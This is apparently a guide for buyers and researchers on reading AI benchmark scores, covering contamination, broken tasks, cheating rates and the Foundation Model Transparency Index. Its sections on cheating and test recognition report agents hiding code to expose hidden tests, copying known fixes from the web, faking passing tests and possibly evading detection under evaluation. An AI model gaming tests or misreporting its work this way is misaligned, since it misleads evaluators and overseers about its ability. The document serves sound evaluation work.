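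Even a careful leaderboard may mix harnesses. Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses and the other models in a simple shared one, and they label each result with the model, harness and effort. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* instead tests all models with a uniform setup.

### Public tasks and train-test overlap

Train-test overlap is mainly a risk with public tasks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much it can raise the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the first. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition,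 the second copy scored 40% and the first scored 21.7%. A copy trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, so a high score alone is poor evidence of overlap.

Outsiders look for overlap between a model's training data and a test by asking the model to recall test material, by rewriting the questions, or by writing new ones. Recall gives the most direct evidence. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, to see whether they would reveal the contents of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. All of them reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

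*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a simpler probe on four base models, which have only been through pre-training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, including a typo from one HumanEval problem.

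When the researchers then counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. This correction is too harsh, because a model may well be able to solve a question it has also memorised, and ERNIE's corrected HumanEval score of under 4% surely understates its ability. But the DeepSeek and Tencent models lost no more than 1.5 points under the same rule, so the difference between the developers is real.

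Testers can use that probe only if the developer releases the base model. For other models, they often rewrite the questions. MaxxBench, for example, makes small changes to 89 coding tasks from an existing benchmark, such as requiring lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The models may have memorised the original tasks or been trained on similar ones, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Testing a model known not to have seen the originals would help separate these explanations, because only a drop larger than that model's would suggest familiarity with the test.

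*Test of Time* (2025) describes a method in which testers use new questions to compare a model's scores on material from before and after its announced training cutoff. The method's weakness is that the newer questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

None of these probes can show that a model hasn't seen a test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how much overlap an audit could miss. Suppose an auditor probes $m$ questions, and seen and unseen questions differ on the auditor's measure by $e$ standard deviations on average. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest share of seen questions that the auditor can detect is roughly

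$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

For a 400-question test and a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives the audit a 25% chance of detecting that a model trained on a tenth of the test. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula works badly for small samples, so it is useful only for a first estimate. They also cite a study of 25 models in which 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct.

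*LeakScale* (2026) notes that post-training can make overlap between test questions and training data even harder to detect. Developers who can search their own training data still miss some of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a scan for matching runs of eight tokens, but acknowledges that the scan won't find paraphrased or translated test questions. A newly written question may also draw on a document in the model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that for models with closed weights, the accurate entry for overlap is often "unknown", and buyers should use that word in their records too. Private tasks avoid much of this problem while they remain private.

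### How many tasks, and how many of them work

If a model passes a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The Wilson score interval works better near 0% and 100% than the usual margin of error, and a reader can calculate it from just a percentage and a task count. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues used, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, and their 95% intervals mostly overlap. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, Opus scored 98.0% and Fable 92.2%, a difference of only three tasks (50 against 47). The intervals there are 89.7–99.7% and 81.5–96.9%, so the scores don't clearly show that Opus is better.

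The law partner can do the same with Harvey LAB-AA, which has 120 tasks. A score of 80% has a margin of error of up to 7 points either way, so she shouldn't pay more for a model that scores 83%.

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a score, but not for tasks whose tests are wrong. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so many correct fixes fail.

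OpenAI found faults in about 59% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is easy to misquote as 59% of the full 500. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and this is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If no honest solution can pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would then have come increasingly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required.

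OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit and withdrew the recommendation. This time an automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249.

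OpenAI's resulting estimate of about 30% for SWE-bench Pro is a share of the whole public set. The equivalent share for SWE-bench Verified is at least 16%, so comparing 30% with 59.4% doesn't show that SWE-bench Pro is the cleaner benchmark.

Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro V2. Many of the 480 needed changes only to their grading files, so the count doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks were impossible. In one repaired task, the instructions led models to report an application as "Sample.app" when the hidden test expected "Sample". Every system had failed this task, but all five shown in the comparison solved it after engineers corrected the instruction.

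Weak tests can also accept wrong answers. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The top five agents then lost an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. METR (2026) compared the benchmark's automatic grader with review by software maintainers, and warned that a naive reading of the scores may overestimate how useful agents are. A benchmark can therefore understate what models can do on some tasks and overstate it on others, and these errors may not cancel out.

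### How the testers scored cheating

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes, and to 71 hours when it left them out.

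The lowest figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while the highest credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Anyone who quotes only one should at least state how METR treated cheating.

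Coding agents can also look up the answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. Jain's company, Cursor, then sealed the projects' history and restricted internet access. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a commercial interest in how rival models look, but the finding is easier to believe because its own model had the largest drop on this benchmark.

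A model that looks up an answer may still have been able to solve the task without it. Opus looked up fixes worth about 55 points of its original score, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer look them up. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks anyway.

The effect on measured progress is more serious. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with ordinary access but by 6.0 points under the stricter rules, so more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that models copied solutions from project histories.

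Restricting an agent's network access isn't always enough to make its coding score reliable. Dan and colleagues found that some agents forged software they needed when they couldn't download it. They also showed that an agent could pass a task in the original setup without touching the code, by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that prints "PASSED". Their remedy is to copy the agent's changes into a fresh environment and grade them there. The methods behind a coding score are worth checking for both a restricted network and a clean grading environment.

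The wording of the instructions also affects how often a model tries to cheat. Jain saw more attempts when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping, so two careful testers may report different cheating rates for the same model.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In one of Jain's cases, an agent failed to reproduce a 2019 software bug because the test environment contained a newer version of the program. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug, and went looking for the fix.

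METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. METR warns that a future model that shows much less bad behaviour may have learned to evade detection. Restricting network access doesn't solve this problem, and even a well-run test shows only how the model behaved under test conditions.

### A verification grade

The grade below is this reference's own device for recording how independently and reproducibly a claim has been checked. No standards body uses it.

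| Grade | Who ran the test | Tasks | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An independent body | Private | The body publishes its method and can test other models the same way |
| B | An independent body | Public | Anyone with access to the model can repeat the run |
| C | The developer | Public, or shared with testers | Outsiders have enough detail and access to repeat the run |
| D | The developer | Any | Nobody outside can reproduce the result |

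A claim drops one step if the publisher doesn't state the model version, the harness or the treatment of cheating.

Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 gets an A because ARC Prize ran the test on its Semi-Private set and has published its testing code. ARC Prize has to send the tasks to OpenAI's servers to test the model, so they are not perfectly secret. The 99.9% score also gets an A, since ARC Prize ran that test on the same set. A record of either score therefore has to name the harness to tell them apart.

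Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 gets a B. Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI, neither of which developed the model, ran it with restricted network access and graded the results in a clean environment. But the tasks are public, and the original fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have memorised the fixes in training, which their precautions can't prevent.

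Astra's 100% on ExploitBench gets a D for now. The figure comes from OpenAI, and ordinary customers probably couldn't repeat the test because their version of Astra has cyber safeguards. The claim may well be true. The grade would rise if a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has already tested Astra without those safeguards, ran ExploitBench and published the result.

A score can earn a high grade and still be imprecise. METR, an independent body with a published method, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, but an insurer that based its premiums on that estimate would be relying on a figure METR itself doesn't trust.

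## Scoring developers' transparency with an index

Many of the facts a reader needs to judge a published test score can only come from the developer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much such information companies publish. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include all frontier models and some smaller models in the index. Researchers from several American universities run the index and have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

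The fall in the average score, from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, overstates how much disclosure declined. About 11 of the 17 points come from scoring a different set of companies. The other six come from new questions, missing reports and real cutbacks in disclosure. The cutbacks are easiest to see in individual companies.

### How a company gets its score

The index asks 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about one flagship model per company. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into the model, such as data, compute and labour (the "upstream" domain). Another 30 concern the model itself, including its test results and release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as usage, monitoring and acceptable-use rules (the "downstream" domain). If $x_{ci}$ is 1 when company $c$ discloses enough to satisfy indicator $i$, and 0 otherwise, the company's score is

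$$S_c=\sum_{i=1}^{100}x_{ci}$$

Every indicator in the index has the same weight. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 companies do, and one point for publishing how much compute its final training run used, which only two do.

In spring 2025 the researchers approached 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. The researchers wrote the reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), using only what those companies had published. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or didn't reply. According to Wan and colleagues, one company said that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for firms that focus on business customers, although the three highest scorers are all such firms.

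Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator independently. They disagreed on 138, an agreement rate of 89.4%, and settled those cases by discussion. The rate is a little flattering, because most answers were "no" and two people guessing would often have agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}\approx\frac{0.894-0.572}{1-0.572}\approx 0.75$$

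Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both scorers say "yes" 31% of the time, which was roughly the average score at that stage. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.75 is still good.

Next, the researchers sent each company its draft score and gave it a week for a first reply. On average, companies corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The final score therefore depends partly on how much work a company puts into the process. IBM, which scored 95, wrote almost all of its answers in the format of the researchers' examples.

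For the six companies without a report of their own, the researchers also used an AI agent to search for information. On average, it found additional information on 13 indicators per company and missed information the researchers had found on eight. It did best with policies scattered across company websites and added almost nothing on training data and compute, where the answers tend to be deep inside a few technical documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant. The researchers set every score themselves, which is a sensible approach for any organisation running a similar search.

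The index has ties to some of the companies it covers. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team finalized the scores, according to the paper. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The best safeguard is that outsiders can check the work, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects all 13 reports.

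### Results by topic

Companies averaged 27% of the available points in the upstream domain, 46% for the model itself and 49% downstream. The differences between individual topics are much larger. The table shows the share of points on nine topics for the average company, three frontier developers and IBM.

| Topic | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
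| Usage data | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Compute | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| How the company acquired data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Release | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% | 100% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

Although 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, few gave the details needed to check them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each got only one of the four points for capabilities, the one for publishing results. They didn't get the point for listing the abilities they targeted in post-training. Such a list would help readers judge whether a high benchmark score reflects general ability or practice at similar tasks.

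Companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results at release, and only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Eight companies described the safeguards they added in post-training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well they work. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

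The upstream domain has the widest spread of scores. IBM got all 34 points, and Midjourney and Mistral got none. Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. Meta was the only large American technology company apart from IBM to disclose any. It reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of CO2-equivalent emissions based on where it used the electricity, and 0 tons after accounting for its clean energy purchases. Anyone who quotes such a figure has to say which method produced it.

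Averages for groups of companies need more caution, because a single company can change them a lot. The five companies whose flagship model has open weights averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight. Without IBM, the open-weight group's average falls to 39, so IBM accounts for most of the lead. The gap between business models depends less on any one company. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, so a buyer can't assume that a company selling mainly to businesses will be transparent.

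### How much transparency really fell

The 2024 average covers 14 developers and the 2025 average covers 13, but only nine companies appear in both.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
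| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

In this table, AI21 Labs' 2024 score of 75 is its 2023 score of 25 plus the 50-point gain reported in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The 2025 paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31), but only 46 and 31 reproduce the published average of 40.69.

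The fall of 17.2 points has three parts. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged 62.6, and dropping them lowers the average by 2.6 points. They include the BigCode project, which had that year's top score of 85. The nine companies that stayed lost 6.1 points on average. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, lowers the average by another 8.5 points. The index had never scored these four companies before, so it recorded no decline in their transparency.

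The average fall of 6.1 points isn't a typical change, because the nine companies' scores moved in very different directions. The average fall would be 2.3 points without Mistral and 10.8 without IBM.

#### Who wrote the reports

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025. Who writes the report can make a large difference to the score, because a company can include facts it has never published before. In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the six others averaged 25. Those seven lost only 1.9 points on average from 2024 to 2025.

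The reporting method doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that require something public that the researchers could hardly have missed, such as open weights or a change log. Companies with their own reports got 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others got 3.5. The companies that didn't write a report seem to be somewhat less transparent anyway. Mistral, for example, had also switched its flagship from an open-weight model to a closed one.

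Declining to write a report is also a loss of transparency. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached in 2024 agreed to report, but only 30% did in 2025. These percentages overstate the change because the researchers approached a different and longer list of companies in 2025. The 2025 list included at least 11 companies that had reported in 2024. Seven of them reported again, while Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI did not.

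#### New questions

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and produced the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. They deliberately made many indicators stricter. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for almost any clear description of several capabilities, but it must now list the capabilities it trained for. A company must also publish its code and prompts for its results to count as reproducible. The earlier standard was lenient in general, and Bommasani and colleagues say they usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point.

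Some changes made points easier to get. Companies now need to disclose only the five largest data sources of each kind, and they can get credit for naming another party that holds the information, as IBM and Writer both did. On balance, the new edition is still most likely harder, so part of the six-point fall would probably have happened even if every company had disclosed as much as before.

But a harder test doesn't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost two. Meta's score fell in all three domains, by eight points upstream, 13 for the model and eight downstream, while IBM's rose in all three. Comparing companies within the same edition is therefore safer than comparing a company's scores across editions. Of the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second to last in 2025.

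#### The earlier rise

The rise from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024 also needs scrutiny. The questions were identical, but in 2023 the researchers searched for public information, while in 2024 they asked companies for reports. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators in the process, which added 14.2 points to the average score. The gain was real, since the information became public, but it came largely from asking companies for it. No two editions used both the same questions and the same method.

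The average for the six companies in all three editions went from about 36 to 54 and then to 43. It is still seven points above where it started, though Meta lost 23 points and OpenAI 13, while AI21 Labs gained 41 and Amazon 27.

Some gaps in disclosure have persisted through every change in the index's method. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) found that no developer disclosed significant information about its flagship model's downstream impact, such as the number of users. Detailed usage figures were still missing in 2025.

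#### Facts that companies stopped publishing

Wan and colleagues provide the best evidence of a real decline by comparing what companies wrote on the same subject in 2024 and 2025, without relying on scores. They give examples of facts that disappeared. For its earlier flagship model, AI21 Labs had disclosed a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, training compute of $6.00\times10^{23}$ FLOP and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh. It published none of these figures for the new one, and on environmental impact it pointed instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. AI21 Labs has the third-highest score in the index, so a company can score well and still disclose less than it used to.

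OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider and said less about how it enforces its usage rules. GPT-4's system card described penalties ranging from warnings to bans, and automated systems that flag possible violations. In the o3 system card, Wan and colleagues found only a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may break the rules. Meta listed the kinds of content that Llama 2 should not produce but published no similar list for Llama 4.

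Meta disclosed in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it disclosed that it had used 7.38 million hours of H100 time, but not how many chips. Wan and colleagues count this example as a partial loss of transparency, but the hours are more useful for estimating training compute, because a chip count helps little unless the reader also knows how long the chips ran.

Another example, Mistral's switch to a closed flagship, may already be out of date, since Medium 3.5 has downloadable weights.

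Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the decline, so they can't show how common it is. Scoring the nine unchanged indicators for the nine companies in both years would be fairer, and would mean comparing only 81 pairs of answers. The paper discusses these disclosures but gives no total for them. A research group could work out the total from the published reports in a few days, and would learn more about the trend than from the headline average.

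The evidence so far supports the claim that Meta, OpenAI and some other leading developers published less about their 2025 flagship models than about the models before them, but not the claim that the typical company became 30% less transparent.

### Using the index to assess a supplier

A buyer will usually learn more from a handful of indicators than from the total. The law partner might choose four that affect her clients or her confidence in the model: a policy on keeping and deleting users' data, a protocol for numbering and retiring versions, risk results at release, and evidence that the safeguards work. These are the 2025 results for three possible suppliers:

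| Indicator | OpenAI (o3) | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention and deletion policy | Yes | No | No |
| Versioning protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk results at release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Points on these four | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Points on all 100 | 35 | 46 | 41 |

OpenAI has the lowest total of the three but the best result on her list. Anthropic scores higher overall because it satisfies 13 indicators that OpenAI doesn't, while OpenAI satisfies only two that Anthropic doesn't. One of those two is the policy on retention and deletion. Anthropic didn't make clear how a deletion request would affect the data for models in training or future models. For an office that uploads clients' contracts, that indicator could easily matter more than those 13 combined.

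The table is only a starting point for a purchase in November 2026, because the newest edition on Stanford CRFM's page is from December 2025 and all three suppliers have since released newer models. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show developers being more open about training data, because EU law now requires them to publish a summary of it. The partner should look for that edition first. If she can't find it, she can answer her four questions from the suppliers' current documents.

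She should write down the questions, and what would count as a "yes", before she looks at any supplier's answers. Otherwise she may set the standard to suit the supplier she already prefers. Two people should score separately, then compare their scores, as the index team does. She can then send each supplier its draft score and ask for corrections. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part in the index because customers were asking about transparency, and others said they share more with customers than with the public.

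She should record private answers in a separate column, because they may be all she needs to sign a contract but they aren't transparency. She should also keep the scores from before and after the suppliers reply. In the index, replies raised scores by almost ten points on average, so a supplier that ignores her email will look worse than one that answers, even if both have published the same amount. If she wants to compare suppliers again next year, she has to keep the same questions, but she can put new ones on a second list with its own total.

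#### Ratings of safety practice

Two other sets of ratings are easy to confuse with the transparency index. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI companies manage risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. Both judge whether a company's practices are good, whereas the transparency index mostly measures whether the company has disclosed them. A company that published a recklessly high threshold for acceptable risk could still earn the index's point for disclosing it, but it should get a poor mark from a safety rater.

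An insurer would probably care more about the safety ratings, and a research group more about the index. The two are not fully independent, because safety raters also rely heavily on what companies publish. A secretive company may therefore do badly on both, even if its safety work is better than outsiders can tell.

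## Recording what each model release discloses

The transparency index comes out about once a year, which is too infrequent for tracking individual models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models in a single week around the start of September 2026 (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, 2026). An organisation can record what developers disclosed about each model in a release log, a spreadsheet with one row per release.

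The law partner could log only the main models of her three possible suppliers, while a public body might log every frontier model. Both logs have to distinguish information a developer left out from information nobody has looked for yet.

### What goes in a row

| Field | What to enter | Typical partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | First day outside customers could use the model, plus the date of general access | Only a month |
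| System card date and lag | Date of the first version, and days since release | A card for another model in the family |
| Parameters | Total number | A figure for a different size |
| Training compute | FLOP for the final training run | Chip hours without a FLOP figure |
| Data summary | Named sources and their sizes | General categories |
| Test methods and code | Version tested, harness, prompts and code | Scores with only some of the settings |
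| Outside evaluators | Who they were and what each published | Names without findings |
| Known limitations | Specific failures and how often they occur | General warnings |
| Change log | Dated changes for each version | Undated notes |
| Later edits | What changed in the documents, and when | (The organisation fills this in itself) |

The log needs a rule for release dates because developers often release a model in steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Code lists an initial release on 24 February 2025 and a general release on 22 May. Counting from the later date would shorten any documentation lag by 87 days, so the log should use the earlier one.

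The version tested matters because a developer may test one version and release another. Under the format for reporting AI tests proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), developers would report whether the results come from an earlier version of the model, when they ran the tests, who received the results at each stage, and whether they left any evaluations unpublished. Developers will rarely volunteer the last detail, but a supplier may provide it if a customer asks.

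Outsiders' estimates of parameters and compute belong in a separate column from the figures developers report. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but frontier developers have stopped reporting them. Training compute, which outsiders can estimate, kept rising over the same period. Mixing reported and estimated figures in one column would hide that developers had stopped reporting.

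### Coding partial disclosure

Recording a disclosure as a plain yes or no loses too much information. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic's system card for that model lists data from Anthropic's web crawler, other public data, non-public data, data from customers who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. This list gives customers some useful information about opting in, but it gives researchers very little information about which sources the model was trained on.

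Some statements disclose even less. DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks in a general document about its models, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). A reader can't link this statement to any particular model's results.

Seven codes cover most cases:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Specific enough to use or check | IBM's training compute for Granite 3.3 |
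| Partial | Some specifics, with important gaps | Opus 4.6's categories of training data |
| Claim only | The developer says it did something but gives no result | DeepSeek's statement on safety evaluations |
| Withheld | The developer says it won't publish the fact | GPT-4's size |
| None found | Somebody searched and found nothing | Safety evaluations of Perplexity's Comet browser |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit | Anthropic's parent company |
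| Not checked | Nobody has looked yet | A system card still waiting to be read |

Staufer and colleagues use similar markers, and also distinguish "None found" from "None", which they use when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist. This distinction is worth keeping in the notes, because the partner knows much more if a supplier confirms in writing that it ran no outside tests than if she failed to find any.

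*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes four levels of public disclosure for outside reviews: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. These correspond closely to "None found", "Claim only", "Partial" and "Full". According to the paper, outsiders can't learn the findings from a bare statement, so they can't judge whether the developer dealt with any problems.

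If you turn the codes into numbers and average them, a few vague statements can make up for a missing fact that the buyer needs. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards (another name for documents of this kind) on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, and the averages for individual models ran from 0.68 to 2.70. It also reports how often each aspect scored zero, which is easier to interpret. Someone keeping a log can similarly count how many releases have each code in each field.

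Staufer and colleagues had each expert fill in one group of fields for all 30 agents to keep the standard consistent. A second person then reviewed every entry, and the team found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350 fields. The transparency index's scorers disagreed more often, but they worked independently, and a reviewer who starts from a colleague's answer will probably object less. Two people should separately code the few fields that could decide a purchase.

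Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

### Saving copies and recording edits

Developers can change a web page without telling anyone, so the organisation should save its own copy of every document on release day. A PDF preserves the layout, and a plain-text copy makes versions easy to compare. Submitting the page to a public web archive gives others a copy they can check. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source they linked.

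Someone should save the documents again a week, a month and a quarter after release, and run a text comparison each time. Any substantive change should get a dated note in the row, and the old entry should stay visible. If a developer adds the training compute two months after release, the log should show the new figure and that it was undisclosed for the first two months.

Anyone who quotes the AI Agent Index needs to give the version, because its figures have changed. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that the researchers had found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields. The current paper and the index's website both give 227. The share of missing safety fields also changed, from 64% to 60% for browser agents and from 63% to 66% for business agents, and the number of agents with known security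 incidents or concerns rose from five to eight. The press release still carries the old numbers.

### What the existing counts include

Three recent counts roughly indicate how much developers leave out. Their percentages aren't directly comparable because they use very different denominators.

Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of 95 notable AI models from 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. Epoch AI selected the 95 models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance and citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list doesn't include every model. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95, so the result depends heavily on what those three companies do.

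The figure also covers only one kind of disclosure. A model could be among the 80 even if its developer published detailed test results and a good data summary. Most of the shift also seems to have happened before 2025. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as unreleased code, but the chart appears to show 80 of 98 unreleased in 2024, almost the same share as in 2025.

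In October 2026, the technology research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed a much wider set of models, covering 857 that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, The Indian Express reports. It could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine (1.1%) was the result available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that didn't meet the firm's standard.

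According to Arab48, the 857 models comprise 741 product models and 116 research models. To count a disclosure, SemiAnalysis required a specific result for a named model, and it didn't apply a flagship's results to other sizes in the same family. If a company publishes thorough tests of its largest model and releases nine smaller versions on the same day, this method counts one disclosure in ten releases. A company that publishes the same tests but releases only the large model gets one in one. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking companies by these percentages because companies name and divide their models differently.

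American companies might also do worse than expected on such a count. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses far more computing power per answer, and OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the difference matters. SemiAnalysis published no comparable figures for American developers, so the 3.6% can't show how far Chinese companies are behind them.

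Another of its findings is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how many small variants are counted. It covers only published tests, however, and the companies may have run such tests privately.

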